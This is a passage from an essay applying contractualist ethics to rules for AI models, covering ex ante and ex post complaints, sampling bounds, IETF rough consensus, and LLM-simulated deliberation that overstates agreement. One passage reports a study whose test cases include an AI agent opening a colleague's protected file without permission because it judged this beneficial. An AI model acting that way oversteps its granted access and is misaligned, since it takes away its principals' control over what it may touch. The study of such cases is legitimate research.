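- **Vaccine 3** leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can already identify.

If death scores 0, a healthy life 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, then vaccine 1 is worth 8 to one child, Ann, and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Someone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If Ann dies, we can still say that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had. We could not say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail, so Frick ranks vaccine 1 above vaccine 3. An *ex post* contractualist would choose vaccine 1 over both others, because some children will almost certainly die under either.

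Frick accepts choosing vaccine 2 over vaccine 1 but rejects choosing vaccine 3 over vaccine 1. Approval rates would barely reflect this difference. If every parent voted for the option with the best prospects for their own child, vaccine 2 would beat vaccine 1 with 100% of the vote, and vaccine 3 would beat vaccine 1 with 99.9%.

The *ex ante* approach could also permit rule A if the danger were rare enough. Suppose picking a contact is a burden of 1 for every user, and being found by a violent relative is a burden of 100,000. If A would lead to this for one user in 200,000, and nobody can tell who, each user's expected burden is 0.5 under A and 1 under B, so A is in everyone's interest beforehand. Among ten million users, however, about fifty would be found, and each of them would have a far stronger complaint afterwards than anyone would have about picking a contact.

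Adding up the burdens also favours A in this example, by 5 million to 10 million. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as half of a dilemma. If contractualists assess complaints *ex post*, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policies. If they assess them entirely *ex ante*, it is unclear how their theory differs from adding up costs and benefits.

Rüger's main objection uses a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one weak box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, shooting at the weak box has an expected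 value of 9.62 for each hostage (25/26 × 10), while shooting at the others has an expected value of 9.52, so every hostage would want the villain to shoot at the weak box.

The hostages would vote unanimously for an option that kills one of them to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this acceptable. Frick could answer that each hostage would get the best available prospects, but the person in the weak box is certain to die whether or not anyone can see who it is.

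Frick accepts that his approach needs to be supplemented by other principles. In one of his cases, we can spend money either to rescue a trapped miner or to reduce a fatal risk for each of his colleagues from 3% to 1%. The trapped miner's complaint is stronger than any single colleague's, so Frick would rescue him even if there are a hundred colleagues and we expect two of them to die as a result. With a thousand colleagues and twenty expected deaths, he thinks rescuing the miner goes too far.

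Steuwer proposes a position between the two approaches. In a case he takes from Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster only by releasing a hazard in Florida or California. In Florida, a particular man would lose his leg. In California, one of forty million people would die, someone with a genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify. One Californian is therefore already certain to die if the government chooses California, even though each seems to face only a tiny risk, and Steuwer gives that person's complaint its full weight. If a giant roulette wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be certain to die beforehand, and he would discount each person's complaint to reflect a one-in-forty-million risk.

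Steuwer's distinction works well for the location-sharing case. Some users may already be in danger when the company adopts rule A, even if the company doesn't know who they are and some of them don't know they are in danger. Their complaints should reflect their own high risk, not the low average risk of all users. A user whose brother becomes violent years later, through events nobody could have predicted, has a weaker complaint against the decision to adopt the rule.

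But she may have a strong complaint against continuing to apply the rule to her. Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. One lets them speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see if the delay would kill their five patients. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Similarly, even if the company could justify adopting rule A, it should not follow the rule once the assistant has evidence that a particular user is hiding from her brother. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that a purely *ex ante* theory cannot explain why the victims of a risky but acceptable practice should be compensated.

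Approval ratings record how people see their prospects before the outcome, so they are a rough guide even to *ex ante* complaints. If all hundred people understood their own risks and preferred A to B, this would be good evidence that A was in everyone's interest beforehand. The original 92% approval is not good evidence of this, because the three people who gave A a 1 already knew they were in danger. They have a strong complaint on either approach. The company could ask everyone again after a year how the rule had affected them, but it would not hear from anyone who had died or stopped using the assistant.

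### What the size of a majority can show

A large majority matters most on a fully aggregative view. Muñoz notes that majority rule agrees with the principle of saving the greater number when everyone has the same amount at stake, prefers what is best for themselves, and has no special claim on the rescuer. So if two rules differed only in which users had to complete a five-minute form, a vote would be a good guide to which rule took less of people's time overall.

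The approval rate is a weaker guide to the choice between A and B. A's 92% approval is some evidence that few people would be worse off under it, but it doesn't show how much worse off they would be. Someone who adds up burdens needs to know d as well as the number of people on each side. Someone who follows Parfit also needs to know how badly off those people already are.

Limited aggregation requires sorting the complaints before counting them. The seven people's complaint about the extra step is excluded, which leaves three serious complaints against A and no relevant complaint against B. If B caused lasting injuries, the number of people injured would matter, but the number who approved of each rule would still be a poor substitute for it.

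Under the individualist restriction, the size of the majority does not matter. A woman in hiding has the same complaint against rule A whether 92 people or seven million approve of it, and the only way to answer her is to find someone who would bear at least as great a burden under every alternative.

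## Finding objections and judging their strength

Before a company can answer the objection of a woman in hiding, it has to learn that people in her position exist and judge how serious her objection is compared with everyone else's. Scanlon's test is useful in practice only if someone can do both.

### When nobody in a sample objects

Suppose a company shows a rule to n randomly chosen users and none of them objects. If a share p of all users would object, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

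p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives this bound for several sample sizes. It also gives the chance that a sample includes anyone with a problem that affects one user in a thousand, which is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People asked, none objecting | Upper bound on the share who would object | Chance of including someone with a 1-in-1,000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 18% |
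| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Most groups in the Habermas Machine experiments had five members. If five random users all accept a rule, almost half of all users might still object to it. If all 200 members of a randomly chosen citizens' assembly accept it, 1.5% of users might still object, which is 150,000 people out of ten million. If a problem affects one user in a thousand, there is a more than 80% chance that nobody in the assembly has it.

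These figures assume that everyone with an objection voices it. If only a share s of objectors would speak up, the correct bound is the original divided by s. About a fifth of participants never posted a message in the online discussions analysed in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026). If objectors kept quiet at the same rate, the bound for 200 people would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%. People in hiding have more reason than most to keep quiet. If only one objector in five spoke up, the bound would be 7.4%.

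A sample also gives no information about people who had no chance of being in it. Suppose 2% of users, such as people in hiding, never answer invitations from strangers. All of them might object, so if the upper bound for everyone else is 1.5%, the bound for the whole population is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.015, or about 3.5%. Asking more people cannot bring it below 2%. The sample also leaves out people who will start using the assistant next year.

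Under Scanlon's test, one person can raise a generic complaint for everyone in the same position, so the company can look where serious complaints are likely instead of enlarging a random sample. If half the residents of a women's refuge would recognise the danger in rule A, there is a 97% chance that a group of five residents would include at least one of them. But the company would only think of asking at a refuge if it already suspected a problem, so a random sample is still useful for finding problems that nobody suspects.

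### Rough consensus

Someone has to sort the serious objections from the rest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has long tried to do this without voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes its method, "rough consensus". A working group discusses a proposal, mainly on a mailing list, and its chair judges whether the group has properly considered every objection. The group has to address each objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. It may agree that a proposal has a real shortcoming and still decide that the drawbacks of fixing it are too great, as long as it can explain why to the person who objected.

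Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A and hears several objections. The chair then asks about format B, hears even more, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. A better question would have been whether anyone could not live with A, and why. In the location-sharing case, asking who is unhappy would produce eight objections to rule A and twelve to rule B. If asked who could not live with each rule, the seven people who mind the extra step would probably not object, and asking for reasons would reveal the danger to the people in hiding.

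Resnick uses two imaginary cases to show how little the number of supporters matters. In the first, a few participants warn that a new protocol will overload networks because it cannot slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus, even if a hundred people reply that the document is ready. In the second, a handful of experts decide to keep a well-understood algorithm, and one member who prefers a more elegant one recruits a hundred people to write in favour of the alternative. The chair asks them for new information and gets no reply. The chair can then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, with about five people for it and a hundred against.

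An objection also still counts after the person who raised it stops arguing. If someone raises a serious problem and then disappears, the group still has to deal with it. Resnick calls it capitulation when someone says "forget it, do what you want", and warns chairs not to mistake this for agreement. He also rejects horse-trading, in which two people each stop objecting to the other's proposal, because it leaves the group with two unsolved problems. An approval rate might rise in all of these cases even though the problems remain.

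This is much closer to Scanlon's test than any vote is, but engineers have an advantage over a panel. They can often find out whether a protocol will overload a network, and a working group has written requirements to check its design against. A panel can't determine by experiment how much privacy is worth.

Rough consensus also doesn't limit which trade-offs a group may accept. A group could listen carefully to the people in hiding, agree that rule A endangers them, and decide that their safety isn't worth an extra step for millions of other users. The group would have addressed the objection in Resnick's sense, but under Scanlon's theory it would still have to point to someone with a comparable complaint against rule B.

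Resnick was describing an ideal, not how the IETF always works. He wrote the document because he thought working groups were increasingly letting the majority win without considering what the minority had said.

### Who decides that an objection has been answered

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a similar test. The 2026 edition of their joint rules defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. When someone declares such opposition, the committee's leaders decide whether it qualifies. It does only if the opponents have maintained it at meetings with minutes and represent an important part of an affected interest. If the opposition doesn't qualify, the leaders record it and carry on. If it does, they have to try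 in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail.

Whether this would protect three people in a hundred depends on how the leaders define the interests, which the rules let them decide case by case. The three are hardly an important part of the interest if it is "users of the assistant", but they are all of it if it is "users in danger from someone they know".

Leaders could abuse that power by defining an interest so broadly that the most vulnerable people who share it are overlooked. The chair of an IETF working group could declare that the group has answered an objection when it has only repeated its own view. Resnick says a chair can't rely on many people saying "the objection isn't valid" and has to give a proper justification, but the same chair decides whether a justification is good enough. A company that assessed complaints against its own product would have an incentive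 to find them weak.

Both organisations allow appeals, but how much an appeal helps depends on what the reviewers are willing to examine. At the IETF, the chairs of the working group on TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, declared rough consensus to adopt a draft on a new encryption method. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged their decision in August 2025. In its reply, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the Internet Engineering Steering Group found no failures of process by the officials who had handled his complaint, and it declined to address the adoption decision directly.

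Bernstein appealed again in April 2026, this time to the Internet Architecture Board, which denied the appeal. A mailing-list post, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, reproduces the board's clarification that it did not find the chairs' decision outside their discretion. The chairs may have been right, but a reviewer who asks only whether a decision was within someone's discretion may never examine the objection itself. A woman in hiding would gain little from an appeal that showed only that the company had followed its own procedure.

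One ISO/IEC rule limits the leaders' discretion. A national member's vote against starting a new project counts only if it comes with a written justification, and the committee's secretariat may not judge whether that justification is valid. A company could borrow this idea by publishing every reasoned objection next to its reply, with identifying details removed. The company would still decide, but outsiders could see which objections it had left unanswered.

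### Simulated bargaining

Hearing and answering objections takes time, so some researchers want AI systems to work out for themselves what the people affected would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that a system should approximate the agreement that people would reach, and should put in only as much effort as the case deserves. In this version of contractualism, people join an agreement because each of them gains from it. The ideal arrangement x is the one that maximises

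Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off person i is under x than without any cooperation. This is the product from Nash's theory of bargaining, with a real baseline in place of the arbitrary zero of a rating scale.

Working out the ideal arrangement is usually too difficult, so the system chooses a method, m, from a range of options. It could bring the people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or simply apply a rule that it has stored. If a method leads to the arrangement xₘ, the system should choose the method that maximises the expected value of

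Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

where C covers the cost of computing, of storing rules and of asking people for information. A town might forbid noise after 10 p.m., for example. A system that knew that all the neighbours had agreed to a late New Year's Eve party could see that the rule's purpose didn't apply that night. Checking would be worth the effort if the party mattered enough to them.

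The product needs an extra condition, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If rule A left exactly two people worse off than they would be with no assistant, it could still score highly. One therefore has to exclude any arrangement that leaves someone worse off than that baseline. This would rule out A if it made life more dangerous for people in hiding. But if A helped them slightly, the formula would weigh their small gain against other people's convenience. The paper mentions in a footnote that one could aim instead for a solution that nobody could reasonably reject, and suggests that much of its account would still work. But something would then have to replace the product, and Scanlon doubts that the strength of people's reasons can be reduced to amounts.

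The paper also reports an experiment on whether prompts can steer language models between these methods. The researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't contact the colleague who owns it. In half of them, the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit.

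Four models answered the cases under four kinds of prompt: no guidance, instructions to apply the relevant rules, instructions to simulate a negotiation among the people affected, and instructions to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. All the prompts worked almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard cases, applying rules produced little text but often gave the wrong answer, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose balanced accuracy and length well, and it helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

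The experiment counts an answer as right if it matches the researchers' own, and they had worked out their answers to the hard cases by imagining the same kind of bargain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can follow the method, but not that the method finds what real people would accept. The hard cases also leave out the difficulty that matters most for Scanlon's test, because nobody in them loses. The colleague whose file the agent opens would be glad that it did, whereas the people in hiding would be far from glad about rule A.

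Choosing the method by the stakes creates a further problem, because the system has to notice that a case is serious before it decides to think hard about it. When a woman in hiding misses a check-in because of a flat battery, her case looks like any other missed check-in. An assistant that reserves careful thought for unusual cases might apply its stored rule and send her location to her relatives. It would be safer to think carefully once, when choosing the rule, and to take rare users like her into account then.

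### Comparing reasons one pair at a time

The software proposed by Marcos-Vidal and colleagues is closer to Scanlon, because it never adds or multiplies people's interests. They illustrate it with a home assistant that knows one person has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to reveal this. The example considers only privacy and autonomy, and gives each a weight for each person:

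| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The software first discards any reason with a weight below 2, which removes the partner's concern for privacy. It then checks whether each remaining reason belongs to the person who would raise it. A privacy reason counts against disclosure only if the information is about that person, someone else would receive it, and that person has not consented. An autonomy reason counts in favour of disclosure only if that person would receive the information and could use it to make better choices. The smoker's autonomy does not count, because the smoker already knows about the cigarette.

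This leaves one argument on each side. The smoker's privacy, with a weight of 3, defeats the partner's autonomy, with a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. Ten more people with reasons of weight 2 would not change the result.

For the location rules, suppose that being safe from a violent relative has a weight of 3 and avoiding an extra step has a weight of 1. The software would discard the second reason before comparing anything, however many people held it. But it considers one action at a time and compares doing it with not doing it. If the action is "send the location to the relatives", people in hiding have a reason of weight 3 against it, and people who might collapse at home have a reason of weight 3 in favour. Reasons of equal weight defeat each other, so the software would reach no verdict. Rule B would satisfy both groups, but someone would have to propose it before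 the software could consider it.

The result also depends entirely on the weights. They reflect how strongly each person cares about a value, so a man who hates extra steps could give his convenience a 3. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome this way, and that the link between the weights and what someone could reasonably reject is still informal. In practice, they expect designers to set the weights or the system to infer them from context. Generic weights, the same for anyone in a given position, would fit Scanlon's theory better, but somebody would have to justify them.

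So the software still relies on moral judgement, but it puts that judgement into a few numbers that anyone can inspect. A critic can then point to the weight that decided a case and argue that it is wrong. The software can't discover a concern that nobody has entered, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have so far illustrated it only with the cigarette example.

### Simulated participants who agree too easily

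Both proposals need information about the people affected. Having language models play those people and seeing what they object to could be a cheap way to get it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. In the early tests, language models also played the people being interviewed, using invented life stories.

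The researchers ran 1,000 of these discussions on how to govern large groups of AI agents. The simulated people were easily satisfied with whatever text came out, and they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore replaced the written policies with budgets. The simulated people had to divide an entire fund among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data, so more for one priority meant less for another.

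Adding a sentence to a budget can't make it satisfy everyone, as it might with a written statement. A budget also let the researchers measure how far each person got their way. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the person's preferred shares and the group's. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose four equal shares of 25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score would be 80.

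In almost 6,000 budget discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. These factors are unrelated to the strength of a person's reasons. A woman in hiding who told her agent as little as possible and asked it to be polite might have less influence than a man with firm views about extra steps.

Real people liked the system better than these results might suggest. In an experiment with 746 participants, most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, but they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. But satisfaction has the same weakness as approval, because people can be content with an agent that never raised the most serious objection.

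Simulated groups also agree more than comparable human groups do. Shao compared the two using 100 online human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. He gave each participant's pre-discussion answer to a separate AI agent, then let the agents discuss the puzzle.

Of the 45 human groups in which every participant spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. Simulated versions of these groups did so 85% of the time when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first. Much of this agreement didn't come from discussion. When Shao kept the agents from seeing one another's messages, the reasoning agents still reached identical answers in 91% of all 100 groups.

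When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99% of the reasoning groups agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. The study used one main model and a puzzle with a correct solution, so the size of the gap may differ for moral questions. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat agreement among simulated people as evidence that real people have no objections.

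AI agents have a related problem with political questions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews a study of groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In 1,320 of its 1,980 runs, the agents held a discussion, and in the rest they only repeated a survey for comparison. Before any discussion, the agents' survey answers were only about a third as varied as those of the human participants. The agents were polite and justified their views about as well as people do, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Giving them profiles based on real participants made their starting views more varied than the humans', but did not improve their reasoning as a group.

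Flechtner measures that reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index. For every pair of participants, the index compares how similar their views are on the relevant considerations with how similarly they rank the policies. It is high when pairs who agree more on the considerations also agree more on the policies. Flechtner argues that such a measure, unlike ratings, could help show whether users of the Habermas Machine have reasoned their way to common ground or merely found a wording they can all accept.

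That would be useful to know, but the index doesn't measure how serious anyone's objection is. If everyone on a panel ranked rule A above rule B because they thought convenience mattered more than safety, the panel would get a perfect score.

Newer models still produce too little variety. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys, mainly using a version of GPT-6. Across demographic groups, such as women or people aged 60 and over, the gap between the simulated and real answers averaged 29 percentage points. The simulated answers were also too uniform. On the original questionnaire, where people pick two options, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

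For Scanlon's test, this uniformity matters more than the error in the averages. A woman in hiding may have the same age, education and home region as thousands of women in no danger. A model that predicts the same opinion for nearly all of them tends to miss opinions like hers.

### Asking models for objections instead of votes

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated discussions may be better at bringing out arguments than at predicting public opinion. Their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Bringing out arguments is also the more promising use of simulations for Scanlon's test. A prediction that 3% of users will object is hard to check without surveying them, but anyone can assess the argument that a missed check-in might lead a violent relative to someone's door, and its strength doesn't depend on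 whether a person or a model made it.

A company could therefore ask a model to list the positions a rule would put people in, the worst thing that could happen in each, and an alternative that would prevent it. The company could then look for real people in those positions and ask whether the model had described their situation correctly. This would help with the refuge problem by giving the company a reason to contact a refuge before anyone had complained. But people might stop looking once they have a long list, and a model could produce fifty plausible worries about rule B and leave out the one that matters. It could also give the person chairing the process too many trivial objections that all need an answer.

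Models could also help weigh objections by comparing burdens in pairs and explaining each comparison. But a model that views a text too favourably when it plays the people affected may also underrate their complaints when it judges them. Someone would have to compare its judgements with those of people who know the burdens first-hand.

The most direct way to test the value of an approval rate would be to sort dissenters' objections by seriousness and compare the results with the ratings. None of the experiments on machine-drafted statements described so far did this. They recorded how many people disagreed, how strongly, and sometimes how far the text moved towards their views, but not whether anyone had an objection that outweighed the objections to every alternative.

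The search for objections could start with the critiques that participants write for the Habermas Machine. Judges who had not seen the ratings could read the critiques of each popular statement, discard those that concern only style or taste, and compare the burdens described in the rest with what the alternatives would do to other people. More than one judge would have to assess each statement, since careful people can disagree about close cases. If the judges examined 50 randomly chosen statements with high approval and found no serious complaint, the upper bound on the share of such statements that someone could reasonably reject would be about 6%. That figure would assume that the people with the most to lose had been in the groups and had written down their worries.
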